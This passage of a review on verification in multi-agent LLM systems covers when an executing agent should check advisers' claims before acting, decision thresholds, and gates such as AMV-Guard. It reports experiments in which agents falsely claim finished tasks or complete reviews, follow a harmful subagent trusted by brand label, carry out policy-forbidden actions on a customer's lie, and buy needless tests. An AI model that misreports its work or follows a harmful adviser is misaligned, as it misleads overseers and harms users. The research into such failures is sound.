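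However, knowing whom to ask may not lead to better answers. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave six agents one passage each for every question. Two agents always got the useful passages, but none of the six knew which two. A program chose whose answer each agent would read before revising its own, and learned from the quality of the revised answer. After 40 questions, the researchers either kept the program's memory or erased it, then ran 40 more.

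Keeping the memory raised the share of choices that went to another agent with a useful passage by 4.9 percentage points for agents using Qwen3-32B and 4.1 points for those using Gemma-4-31B. But it made no clear difference to the final answers. Their score, which measured overlap with the correct answers, changed by −1.3 points for Qwen and +0.2 for Gemma, and both 95% intervals included zero. Such a small shift in whom agents consulted would be expected to produce only a small gain, but the Qwen interval makes even a gain of more than about 0.6 points unlikely. The agents saw each other's answers but not the passages, which probably made it hard to recognise a good answer.

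Unlike most executing agents, this selection program received feedback based on the correct answer after every revision. An agent that deletes a table on bad advice may not learn for months that the advice was wrong. An adviser's record can also go out of date, for example if the adviser loses access to the storage. When Chu and colleagues gave the useful passages to different agents in a follow-up experiment, memory's effect on answers was 1.4 points worse than when the roles stayed the same, but this difference could be due to chance. Models may also react to a good record by the wrong amount. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) found that three models always changed or maintained their reliance on a partner as its record warranted, but sometimes bought more protection than they needed.

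### What do names and labels do?

Judging each speaker on each topic takes effort, and Sperber and colleagues note that people often fall back on general impressions. In one experiment they describe, people judged strangers' trustworthiness from photographs, and judgments made after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with those made without a time limit. AI agents often see a label naming the model or team behind a message, rather than a face.

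Soffer and colleagues tested how such labels affected 12 open-weight models. Each model saw seven peers, labeled as members of its own group or another one, give the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the models conformed when they had to reply without reasoning first.

| How the prompt described the seven peers | Conformity |
|---|---|
| No group label | 13.3% |
| Same model family | 16.4% |
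| A different model family (always GPT) | 6.9% |
| Same colour group, e.g. "Group Blue" | 16.4% |
| Other colour group | 4.2% |
| "Safety-aligned" | 19.6% |
| Not "safety-aligned" | 6.2% |

The rise in conformity to the same model family could be chance, although 10 of the 12 models moved in that direction. The fall for the other family was statistically clear, but the models were probably not weighing what they knew about GPT, because a meaningless colour label had an even larger effect. Conforming less to outsiders also doesn't show better judgment, because the models would presumably have discounted outsiders' correct answers as well.

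An agent has little reason to favour advice from models in its own family. Their mistakes tend to be somewhat more similar to its own, so it would usually learn less from one of them than from an equally accurate outsider. When one peer from the other group gave the right answer, conformity to a wrong majority from the model's own group even rose, to 21.4% averaged over three kinds of group. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects.

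Labels can also affect whom an orchestrator believes. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested orchestrators with four subagents, one of which had a goal that could harm the user. When the labels correctly showed which subagents came from the orchestrator's model family, the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks. With the labels reversed, the figure was 74.6%. The labels may not explain the whole increase, because the models behind them also changed in the paper's printed examples.

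An orchestrator can stay with the adviser it first trusted despite contrary evidence. When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrators still acted on that response 72.0% of the time on average. In the same software, the rate was 48.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.0% for Kimi K3.

Certified labels stop an adviser from posing as a different model, but they don't show whether its claims are true. In tests with one orchestrator model, certifying the labels as genuine increased harm in all three software systems. Hiding the names improved most of the measures that Mao and colleagues used, including how well the orchestrator noticed risks, but harm rose slightly in two of the three systems.

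An owner would probably lose little by hiding the advisers' model names and instead showing the executing agent how each adviser got its information. Knowing that an adviser "listed the files at 14:05" helps the agent judge a claim about a backup much more than knowing that the adviser is GPT or Claude. The system should take this description from its own log of tool calls, because an adviser could say it had checked the files when it hadn't.

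## When is a check worth its cost?

Even if the executing agent knows how each adviser got its information, the advisers may still be wrong, and the agent must decide whether the risk justifies a check. In a 1966 paper, Ronald Howard, an engineering professor at Stanford, showed how to value information by how much better you can expect to do if you decide after seeing it instead of before (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). The information theory of the time measured only how improbable a message was. By that measure, news that dinner is whale steak is as informative as equally unlikely news that you have lost everything on the stock market.

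Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its costs could be anything from 0 to 1 and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. The company's best bid is 1.25, which earns it 0.28 on average. Knowing its costs exactly would raise that average by 0.01, while knowing the rival bid would double it. The rival bid is only twice as uncertain as the costs, but knowing it is 27 times as valuable because the company can then control whether it wins the contract.

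No check can be worth more than perfect information about the same question. *Value of Information* (2026) applies Howard's measure to AI agents that must decide whether to ask a person for more information.

### A check must be able to change the action

Suppose in the backup case holding costs $50, and the read-only query costs $1 and is never wrong. Deleting the table costs nothing if the backup exists and L dollars if it doesn't. If L is $30, perhaps because the table is easy to rebuild, deleting costs less than holding even without a backup. The query is then worth nothing, because the agent should delete the table whatever the result.

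Doctors face the same situation. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* discusses HIV patients in Uganda who may have tuberculosis. If a patient is very likely to have it, a negative Xpert result doesn't lower the probability enough to rule out treatment, so the doctor should start treatment without the test. Chu and Huang found that language models sometimes spend resources on tests that can't help them.

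Now suppose that L is $100 and that there is a 20% chance the backup is missing. Without the query, the expected loss from deleting the table is 0.2 × $100 = $20. The query has an 80% chance of finding a backup, which reduces the expected loss to zero, and a 20% chance of finding none, which raises it to $100. These outcomes still average $20, so on average the query does not reduce the expected loss from deletion. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that this average reduction is always zero, before subtracting the cost of the check, so an agent that valued checks this way would never run one.

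The query is valuable because its result can change the agent's decision. In the 20% of cases with no backup, the agent holds and loses $50 instead of $100. This saves $10 on average, or $9 after the cost of the query.

### When to run a perfect check

Let p be the probability that the backup is missing. The agent has three options, with these expected losses:

- delete the table at once: pL
- run the query, then delete the table if the backup exists and hold if it doesn't: 1 + 50p
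- hold without running the query: 50

An agent that would otherwise delete the table should run the query if pL is greater than 1 + 50p. Dividing by p gives the rule:

L > 50 + 1/p

The value of p depends on how the advisers got their information. The table uses the probabilities worked out earlier for three advisers who all say "finished".

| How the advisers got their information | p | Expected loss from deleting at once, if L = $100 | Expected loss from checking first, if L = $100 | Check if L is above |
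|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each inspected the storage separately | 1/65 | $1.54 | $1.77 | $115 |
| There is a 50% chance that they share a log | 0.137 | $13.68 | $7.84 | about $57 |
| All three repeat one log | 0.2 | $20.00 | $11.00 | $55 |

If L is $100, the agent should delete the table at once when the advisers inspected the storage separately, and check first in the other two cases. But the advisers' independence matters only within a narrow range of losses. If L is above $115, the agent should check in all three cases. If L is very large, holding is better than deleting unchecked, but checking is better than both as long as p is below 98%. So the owner of a valuable table doesn't need to estimate L precisely or find out whether the advisers share a log.

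The advisers' independence matters more when checks are expensive. If the only check is a test restore that costs $20, the rule becomes L > 50 + 20/p. The threshold is then $1,350 for three independent advisers and $150 for three who all repeat the same log.

### When the check can be wrong

Suppose the query gives the right answer only 90% of the time, whether or not the backup exists, and that p is 0.2. Out of 1,000 cases, 800 have a backup and 200 don't. The query reports a backup in 720 of the 800 and, wrongly, in 20 of the 200. So when the query reports a backup, the chance that it is missing is 20/740, or 1 in 37. The query reports no backup in the other 260 cases, and is right in 180 of them.

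If the agent checks first, deletes the table if a backup is reported, and holds otherwise, its expected loss is $1 for the query, 0.02L for wrong deletions, and 0.26 × $50 = $13 for holding, or $14 + 0.02L in total. This is less than the 0.2L from deleting at once if L is above about $78, and less than the $50 from holding without checking if L is below $1,800. The agent should therefore check if L is in that range, delete the table at once if L is lower, and hold without checking if L is higher.

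When the stakes are high, the agent should stop checking, because the query isn't reliable enough to make deletion acceptable. Suppose L is $10,000. Even after the query reports a backup, there is a 1 in 37 chance that the backup is missing, so deletion has an expected loss of about $270. Holding costs only $50, so the agent would hold whatever the result.

Two checks together can be useful even if neither is worth anything alone. Suppose the agent has two 90% reliable checks whose errors are independent, and deletes the table only if both report a backup. If both do, the chance that the backup is missing is 1 in 325, so the expected loss from deletion falls to about $31. Including the cost of the checks and the cases where the agent still holds, the plan's expected loss is about $39, compared with $50 for holding straight away. Similarly, in Howard's bidding example, knowing both the company's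 costs and the rival bid is worth slightly more than the sum of what each is worth alone. Running the same query twice might not help, because both runs could produce the same error.

Good advisers can also make a noisy check less useful. If the three advisers inspected the storage separately, the agent should run the 90% reliable query only if L is between about $478 and $28,200. The lower limit is higher than the $115 limit for a perfect check because about 88% of the query's warnings would be false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary $50 hold.

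Doctors have used similar thresholds for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) keeps the stakes fixed and varies the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is low, treat without testing if it is high, and test if it is in between. In the backup case with L at $100 and the 90% reliable query, the agent should delete the table at once if p is below 12%, hold off if p is above 88%, and check if p is between the two.

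### A gate that decides when to check

Wang and colleagues applied this theory to agents that act on their own stored memories. Suppose an agent recorded a shipping address 60 days ago. It can reasonably use the address for a parcel of printed documents, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable, and decline to ship if it can't. The memory is equally reliable in both cases, so the agent can't decide when to check by scoring the memory alone, and the same is true of an adviser's report.

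Wang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed probability of error, rising stakes can take an agent through the three ranges in the backup example: proceed, check, and decline without checking. If a check is imperfect, there is always some level of loss above which the agent should decline without running it. They then built AMV-Guard, a gate that reviews each action before the agent takes it:

1. The gate lists the action's premises, using a language model and the tool's own rules.
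2. It estimates the probability that each premise is false from features such as the memory's age, its source and any conflicting records. A statistical model fitted to other cases turns these features into probabilities.
3. It calculates how much each available check would improve the final decision, and runs the one with the highest value after costs. If no single check is worth its cost, it considers checks in pairs.
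4. It updates the probabilities and repeats the process until no further check is worthwhile. It then approves the action or declines. If a premise is almost certainly false, it sends the agent back to make a new plan.

The gate approves an action only if the action's expected loss is below a fixed limit and the chance of serious loss is at most 5%. These limits make the gate stricter than the rule in the backup example.

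The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with tools for messages and phone settings. Wang and colleagues changed some facts after the agent had stored its memories, and made some checks noisy, contradictory or unavailable. They ran 640 test cases three times each. The table excludes the 40 cases in which the agent initially chose the wrong action.

| Policy | Cases in which a harmful action passed | Average cost of checks | Cases in which an approved action went ahead |
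|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.67% | 0 | 100% |
| Run every usable check | 23.67% | 1.976 | 62.67% |
| Static policy | 0% | 1.843 | 38.83% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.219 | 44.17% |

The static policy had the same information as AMV-Guard but chose all its checks before seeing any results. AMV-Guard's checks cost 33.9% less, and neither policy let a harmful action through. A policy that ran every usable check cost more and still let many harmful actions through, because it had no limit on remaining risk above which it would decline to act.

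AMV-Guard approved an action in 44.17% of cases, including some where the agent proposed a new action after the gate sent it back. Two thirds of the proposed actions were harmful, and the gate approved every safe one. The savings and the share of approved actions could be quite different in a system where most proposed actions are safe.

The absence of harmful actions depended on the gate's limit on expected loss as well as on the value of information. In the main test, this limit was half the cost of declining. When Wang and colleagues raised it to the full cost of declining or above, the gate behaved as if it always proceeded, unless they treated checks as free. This is probably because a wrong action in this environment rarely cost more than declining did, as in the backup example with L at $30.

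Estimating the value of pairs of checks, as well as single checks, raised the share of safe actions that the gate let through from 17% to 100% on the cases used to tune it.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues kept the action and the memories fixed and changed only the size of the loss. AMV-Guard ran checks in 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. In the high-loss cases it let no harmful actions through, while a version that ignored the size of the loss let them through 64.2% of the time. In the medium-loss cases, however, both versions let them through 64.2% of the time.

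The savings also appeared with two other language models, at 42.3% and 58.9%. With one of them, though, the share of cases in which an approved action went ahead was 5.68 percentage points lower than under the static policy.

Harm can occur even when the gate passes no harmful action. Across all 640 cases, the agent did something harmful 7.03% of the time with AMV-Guard and 6.82% with the static policy. These figures include errors in planning and in understanding the request, which the gate doesn't check for.

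The results were weaker on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps where Wang and colleagues tested only the gate's decision rule. Each action had one combined premise and one check. AMV-Guard spent 21.3% less on checks than the static policy and let harmful actions through in 7.89% of cases, compared with 8.42% for the static policy and 18.95% with no gate. The agent completed 28.0% of its tasks with AMV-Guard, 30.5% with the static policy and 35.5% with no gate. The test had only 100 tasks, so the differences between AMV-Guard and the static policy could be due to chance.

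### What if the probabilities are unknown?

The rule depends on a good estimate of p. When Wang and colleagues gave the gate raw confidence scores instead of calibrated probabilities, it ran no checks and let harmful actions through in 65.83% of cases, almost as many as with no gate. An executing agent could make the same mistake by treating three reports of one log as three separate inspections, especially if checks are expensive. The estimate of L can also be wrong. If the owner has to supply it by hand, an error shifts the threshold for checking or declining, and nobody may notice.

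The agent may also not know how reliable the check is. Suppose the query either works perfectly or answers at random because somebody connected it to the wrong server, and the agent has no idea which is more likely. Before the query, the chance that the backup is missing is 20%. If the query reports a backup, that chance falls to 0% if the query works and stays at 20% if it doesn't. If it reports no backup, the chance rises to 100% or stays at 20%. Either result leaves the agent with two possible probabilities where it had one, which statisticians call dilation.

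*Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (Obradović and Ziegler, 2026) shows that dilation can make even a free test unattractive to someone who judges each option by its worst case. In the backup example with L at $100, deleting the table at once has an expected loss of $20. Following the query's answer has an expected loss of $10 if the query works, but $35 if it answers at random, because the agent then holds half the time and deletes the table the other half. An agent that prepares for the worst case would therefore ignore the query. But an agent that is 90% sure the query works has an expected loss of only $12.50 if it follows the answer, and should run the query even if it costs $1. Trying the query a few times on a backup that certainly exists, to see whether it works, might be better still.

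This can happen in practice when researchers measure a test against another imperfect test. Obradović and Ziegler re-examined an influential study that recommended chest scans for detecting COVID-19. The scans had detected 96.5% of the cases that a laboratory test found, but the laboratory test also made mistakes. Obradović and Ziegler found that the data were consistent with dilation. The reported accuracy of a check on an AI agent's work could mislead in the same way if developers measured it against another fallible check.

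### Effects beyond the next action

Free information can't normally harm an agent that knows the relevant probabilities, because the agent can ignore it. But Zhang (2026) points out in *Seen Is Set in Stone* that observing something can have side effects. Opening a message may send a read receipt, and a laboratory test may use up the only sample. In the backup case, a careless test restore could overwrite the live table. The agent should count these side effects against checking.

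Suppose somebody can restore the deleted table for $10. A wrong deletion then costs $60, which is the $10 plus $50 for the same delay that holding would have caused. This is below the $115 threshold, so an agent with three independent advisers should delete the table without running even the perfect query. However, somebody has to notice the mistake while the table can still be restored, and that may itself require a check. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) also notes that a check at the end of a task can reject the result without undoing earlier refunds or cancellations.

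The rule undervalues a check that serves several actions. If the agent has to delete ten tables that depend on the same backup, one query covers all of them. The threshold for each table becomes 50 + 1/(10p), which is about $57 for three independent advisers instead of $115. This assumes the backup stays intact between the query and the last deletion.

Checks can also stop errors from spreading. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model a chain of agents in which each agent may introduce an error or pass on the previous agent's. If each agent introduces an error 5% of the time, then by their formula nearly every output in a long chain ends up wrong without checks, but only about 9.5% do if checks catch half of the inherited errors. Anand and Singh show that an agent can safely consider only the current step if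 its checks don't affect later errors or information. Otherwise it has to look further ahead. They tested the model only on simulated data, so their results don't show how fast errors spread in real systems.

Advisers may also make less effort to get the facts right if they expect the executing agent to check everything. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, similarly argue that a subordinate has more reason to gather information if the boss can't overrule the subordinate's decisions, although the boss then loses some control.

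This matters only if the check is imperfect or doesn't cover every premise. Suppose the query is 90% reliable, and three advisers who used to inspect the storage separately now all repeat one log because they know about the query. Before the query was available, 1 in 65 of the agent's deletions would have destroyed the only copy. With the query, the rate would be 1 in 577 if the advisers still inspected the storage separately, but if they all repeated the log, the check would make each deletion riskier than before, with 1 in 37 destroying the only copy.

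The evidence on whether AI advisers behave this way is only indirect. In the experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, reviewers didn't reliably make teams safer, even though each coder's work had to pass review before it counted as finished. The coders may have relied on the reviewers, or the reviewers may have missed the problems. An owner could test for this by telling the advisers about the query in only some runs and comparing how often they inspect the storage themselves.

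## Do agents check at the right moments, and does it help?

When models are given all the odds and costs, most check too often. Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on the partner, test it, help it or take over its job. The prompt gives the partner's possible reliability and the cost of each action and failure, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best action at every step. Seven models went through each scenario once.

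In 74 of the scenarios, the model decides before the work starts whether to pay a fee to test one of two partners. The test is worth the fee in 42 of these scenarios, and the model should skip it in the other 32.

| Model | Scenarios with all three decisions optimal | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
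| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol made the best first decision in all 74 scenarios. The other six models all bought needless tests, and five of them also skipped useful ones. Buying needless tests was by far the more common mistake. Together, the seven models bought a test in 48% of the cases where they shouldn't have, and skipped one in 7% of the cases where they should have bought it.

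In one scenario, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source of counterexamples. The result would lower the expected cost of later decisions by only 0.046, so buying the test raises the expected total cost by about 0.25, from 10.009 to 10.262. Sol skipped the test, and the other six models bought it. Overall, 61 of the 108 needless purchases were of tests whose results could not have improved any later decision.

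The prompts gave the models probabilities that an executing agent rarely has. One prompt says that the partner has a 0.70 probability of being good at a type of job, and that it succeeds 90% of the time if it is good and 30% if it isn't. Nobody tells the agent in the backup case that there is a 20% chance the backup is missing. Sol's score shows that a model can use such probabilities well, but not that it can estimate them.

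Giving a model better probabilities may not be enough to make it decide correctly. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also told the models the exact probabilities after each new piece of evidence. This corrected 18 decisions across the seven models but made 10 others wrong.

### Acting on claims that nobody checked

Other experiments show agents checking too little. Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCollabBench*, gave one agent in a team a false statement and measured the share of later responses that treated it as true. Across 226 tasks, the share ranged from 17.7% for teams running on GPT-4.1 mini to 40.3% for those running on Llama 3.1 8B. In a separate test with Llama, falsehoods spread further when they were more plausible.

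In one task, the false statement was that two services communicate on port 8080. An agent asked whether traffic on that port ran in both directions so it could write the firewall rules. One annotator read this as doubt, but Mazumder and colleagues counted it as belief because the agent's plan still depended on the wrong port. All four models were small, and the score measures only whether the agents believed the statement, not whether they could check it.

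The agents in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) handled customer requests for an airline. They had a written policy to follow and could read the booking database, so they could have checked their actions. Their tools carried out any well-formed command, even one the policy forbade. With GPT-4o mini, 78% of failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error.

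Some of these agents probably misapplied the policy, but agents also believed customers too readily. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The booking record has the correct information, yet agents got this task right at most once in 16 attempts unless a program enforced the rule.

Agents often fail to check their own work too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that announce when they have finished a task. In 75.8% of their failures on AppWorld, the set of simulated apps that Wang and colleagues also used, the agents reported success but the apps' data showed otherwise. In a multi-agent system, the next agent may assume that such a report, such as "The backup has finished", is true.

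### Why can a model check both too much and too little?

The agents that checked too little were mostly older or smaller models than those that ran needless tests, which explains some of the difference in behavior. But the same model can behave differently depending on how a task presents the check.

Chu and Huang tested Claude Sonnet 5 on seven pairs of scenarios in which it was worth spending a little extra at the start to learn about a partner. In one scenario of each pair, the model could buy an explicit audit. In the other, it could learn just as much by dividing the work so that the outcome revealed how reliable one partner was. Sonnet bought the audit all seven times but never chose the informative division of work. It seems to have recognised the value of information only when the task explicitly offered a test.

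Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, found that signs of trouble matter in a similar way. They gave agents requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". Sometimes the system held two matching reservations, in which case the agent should find out which one the user means. The researchers varied what the search tool returned and recorded how often the agent went ahead. The table gives the results over 16 types of request.

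| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents went ahead | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two records, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models opened the second record whenever the search results included it in their count. When the search gave no sign of a second record, they went ahead about as often as when there was only one. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the tool, whose description suggested that it returned every match, but someone else's flight still gets cancelled. The earlier agents often went ahead even when they could see the count, though most could report it correctly when asked.

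Agents also notice some faults much more reliably than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

These results suggest that models check mainly when a task offers them a test or shows them a discrepancy, and not necessarily when a mistake would be serious. The backup case has neither cue, because the three advisers agree and none of them mentions the query. A model that buys needless audits in a simulation might still delete the table without checking.

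### What does checking gain?

More checking can help or hurt. When Wang and colleagues made an agent run every check it could before acting, task success rose from 68.2% to 74.6% in ToolSandbox but fell from 35.5% to 11.0% in AppWorld. There was more harm to prevent in ToolSandbox, where two thirds of the proposed actions were harmful, than in AppWorld, where about a fifth were. Checking everything in AppWorld also stopped 45% of the safe actions.

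Peng, Ma and colleagues tested a more selective approach in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025). Two agents had to sort objects into bins, but each knew only some of the rules for where objects belonged and could reach only part of the table. On each turn, an agent could move an object, share a rule or ask for one.

With the verifier, the agent proposed four actions per turn. A program rejected any that were physically impossible, repeated information or contradicted what the agent knew, and the agent took the first that passed. GPT-4o solved 51% of 300 puzzles without the verifier and 80% with it. Smaller models that Peng and colleagues had trained on the game gained 10 to 40 percentage points.

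The main extra work is generating four proposals per action instead of one, though games also got shorter. One version of Llama 3.1 8B went from 59% to 89% success while its total number of actions fell from 6,704 to 4,867, so it generated about 2.9 times as many proposals as before. Checking doesn't account for the whole gain, because the program also did some of the agent's reasoning by combining known rules to work out new ones.

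*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) examines checks made after an action. A tool can time out after doing its job, so an agent that simply retries may do the job twice. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send a single welcome message. In the baseline, the prompt told the agent to retry failed calls without checking. In the other version, a program looked up the current state after any unclear result and retried only if the action hadn't happened.

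When faults were most frequent, the check raised success on this task from 64% to 100% of 25 runs. The share of runs with a repeated action fell from 72% to 20%, though such runs could still count as successes. On a second task, recording an invoice, that share fell from 76% to 20%, while success was already 96% without the check.

Each check requires a short wait and a read-only query, and somebody has to define success for every kind of action. The gain over an ordinary agent is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because an agent without the baseline's instruction might sometimes have checked by itself. In a separate comparison, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for an agent that checked and retried if necessary, and 58% for the baseline. The benefit therefore came mainly from checking rather than from retrying more carefully.

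VeriMAP also allows a comparison between specific tests and general ones. Its planner writes pass criteria for each subtask, whereas the verifier in Xu and colleagues' second baseline sees only the subtask's instruction, its context and the executor's output. The table shows the accuracy of VeriMAP and this baseline on three of the five sets of problems, with GPT-4.1 as planner and GPT-4o mini as executor.

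| System | Grade-school maths | Hard programming tasks | Olympiad maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and executor, no verifier | 57% | 28% | 21% |
| Planner and executor, general verifier | 87% | 28% | 29% |
| Planner and executor, planner's own tests | 94% | 41% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 working alone | 92% | 36% | 41% |

The general verifier approved every wrong program on the hard programming tasks. The planner's tests passed a wrong program in 23% of the tasks, but they also failed a correct one in 22%. The tests ran about 17 times per programming task. Xu and colleagues put the added cost at around a tenth of a cent per task, because cheaper models did much of the work.

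The gain is less impressive when compared with the last row of the table. On both sets of maths problems, GPT-4.1 did about as well alone as it did with an executor and tests, so the tests mostly made up for the accuracy lost by delegating to a weaker model. The tests also did worse than a general verifier on questions that required searching news articles. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, VeriMAP got 65% of these right, compared with 79% for the general verifier and 84% for Claude alone.

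### Three ways to bring about a check

An owner can tell the agent to check, have the instructing agent attach a test to each instruction, or use a program that blocks the action until a check passes. No published experiment seems to compare all three on the same tasks.

Prompting is the easiest method to set up, and it can cover situations that nobody foresaw. Zhao and colleagues added a line to the prompt that limited the agent to what the user's words authorised. When the search returned one record but reported a count of two, the line reduced how often the earlier agents went ahead from 54% to 9%. But it also made most of them over 20 percentage points less likely to act when only one record existed and nothing was wrong. Hussain and Nielbo's remedies for conformity similarly made models reject good advice as well as bad.

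A prompt also can't guarantee that an agent will check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a finding that coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files.

Asking an agent for specific doubts may work better. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a method called BLACKSWAN, in which the agent predicts what its next action will achieve and then lists testable ways the prediction could be wrong. Before deleting a table, for example, the agent might suspect that the backup file is empty and check the file's size. BLACKSWAN without extended thinking beat every baseline that used extended thinking by at least 11.7 percentage points. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, it scored 12.7 points higher than the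 same agent without verification.

If an instruction comes with a test, the executing agent doesn't have to think of the check itself. The instructing agent may also know better what the result is for, as VeriMAP's planner does. Sometimes stating the premise is enough. Zhao and colleagues had users make requests such as deleting a folder when the record showed that the folder still contained one item. Agents went ahead 67% of the time if the user said nothing about the contents, but only 28% if the user said the folder was empty. When the folder really was empty, saying so raised the rate from 83% to 95%. Stating the premise therefore made agents better at telling safe deletions from unsafe ones, while the cautious prompt mostly made them less likely to act.

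This worked only for claims about the record the agent was going to change. When the user said there was only one matching reservation but the search showed two, agents went ahead 78% of the time, up from 65% without the claim. They rarely opened the second record in either case. An agent giving instructions should therefore say where to look as well as what should be true, as in "Delete the old table if the storage lists a complete backup of it from last night."

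Such a test is useless if it gets lost as agents pass it along. Mazumder and colleagues tracked identifiers that agents were supposed to pass on word for word. In GPT-4.1 mini teams that had to merge several agents' outputs, the identifiers got only halfway through the team on average. They almost always got through when agents could send them directly.

*PCM* (2026) proposes attaching evidence to messages instead of a test. When an agent sends a message, software adds signed log records that support each claim, and the receiver verifies them. The agents never hold the signing key, so an adviser can't forge a record of having listed the files. But the log may be wrong, for instance if it recorded a failed backup as successful.

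A program that blocks the action doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. Reddy and colleagues wrote four small programs, or gates, that read the airline's database before each change and rejected changes that broke a rule. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and by almost as much in a second, larger set of runs. GPT-5.2's rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they didn't repeat that test, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates need no extra model calls. In the task where the customer lies to get a cancellation, agents with the gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, because the gate checks the booking record whatever the customer says.

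How much a gate helps depends on how accurate its rule is. The cancellation gate blocked 161 actions, all correctly, while the baggage gate blocked 42, 40 of them wrongly. The agent also has to find another way to do the task after a gate blocks it. In one task, the agent kept triggering the gate and failed all five times. Gates added nothing in a retail setting where the tools already enforced the rules.

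Part of the gain may come from the gate's explanation of what to fix. Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether a firm prompt would have worked as well. They argue that it couldn't have helped when the customer lied, because the agent had the rule right but the facts wrong. But a prompt to look up the booking first might have helped.

Some gates check only the form of a command. The gate in *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) inspects shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. It wouldn't help in the backup case, because a command to delete the table is valid even if no backup exists.

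Developers can also build the check into the tool that agents use to find records. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a retail benchmark. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Zhao and colleagues then changed the lookup to require the customer's street and return an account only if the street matched. Agents then completed nearly as many tasks as they had without the second customer, as long as the user knew the street and told the truth.

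In the backup case, a gate could block the table's deletion until a query had found the backup. With the earlier figures of $100 for a wrong deletion, $50 for holding and $1 for a perfect query, the gate would cost about 23 cents more per deletion than acting at once if the three advisers had inspected the storage separately. If they were all repeating one log, it would save $9 per deletion. The gate should run the query itself, because a message that the check has passed is just another adviser's report.

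However, a gate enforces only the premises its author thought of. A gate that checks only for a backup would allow the deletion even if a monthly report still reads the old table. To catch that, the owner needs either an instructing agent that knows about the report and attaches a test for it, or a prompt that gets the executing agent to look for reasons not to delete.

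## What should the agent do when its instructions conflict?

When two advisers disagree, the agent first has to find out why. Suppose one tells it to delete the old table and the other tells it to keep the table for an auditor. Checking whether the backup has finished would do little to resolve the conflict, because both advisers may agree that it has.

| Cause of the conflict | Example | What a check can settle |
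|---|---|---|
| Different beliefs about the task state | One adviser thinks the backup finished, and another thinks it failed | The whole conflict, if the agent can see the storage |
| Different goals | One adviser has to free disk space, and another has to preserve data for an audit | Whether the agent can satisfy both, but not which goal matters more |
| Different authority | A planner orders the deletion, and a security agent forbids it | What the list of permissions says, but not who should decide if the list doesn't cover the case |
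| An instruction is out of date | The owner ordered the deletion on Monday and asked to keep the table on Tuesday | Which order came later, but not always whether the owner meant it to replace the other |

Any of these causes could produce the messages "delete it" and "keep it", so the agent should ask each adviser for its reasons. If one adviser wants to keep the table because the backup failed, the query will settle the conflict. If the reason is the audit, the agent might look for a second disk with room for the table, since moving it there would free the space and preserve the data.

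A conflict can also come from both a changed order and a factual error. The owner may have changed the order on Tuesday after hearing that the backup had failed. If the query shows that the backup finished, the owner's reason was mistaken, but the order stands until the owner withdraws it. The agent should report what it found to the owner and keep the table in the meantime.

### When the majority contradicts itself

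When advisers disagree about facts, the majority's views can contradict each other. Suppose the agent should delete the table only if the backup has finished and nothing still uses the table. Three advisers disagree as follows.

| | Has the backup finished? | Is the table unused? | Delete the table? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adviser B | Yes | No | No |
| Adviser C | No | Yes | No |
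| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

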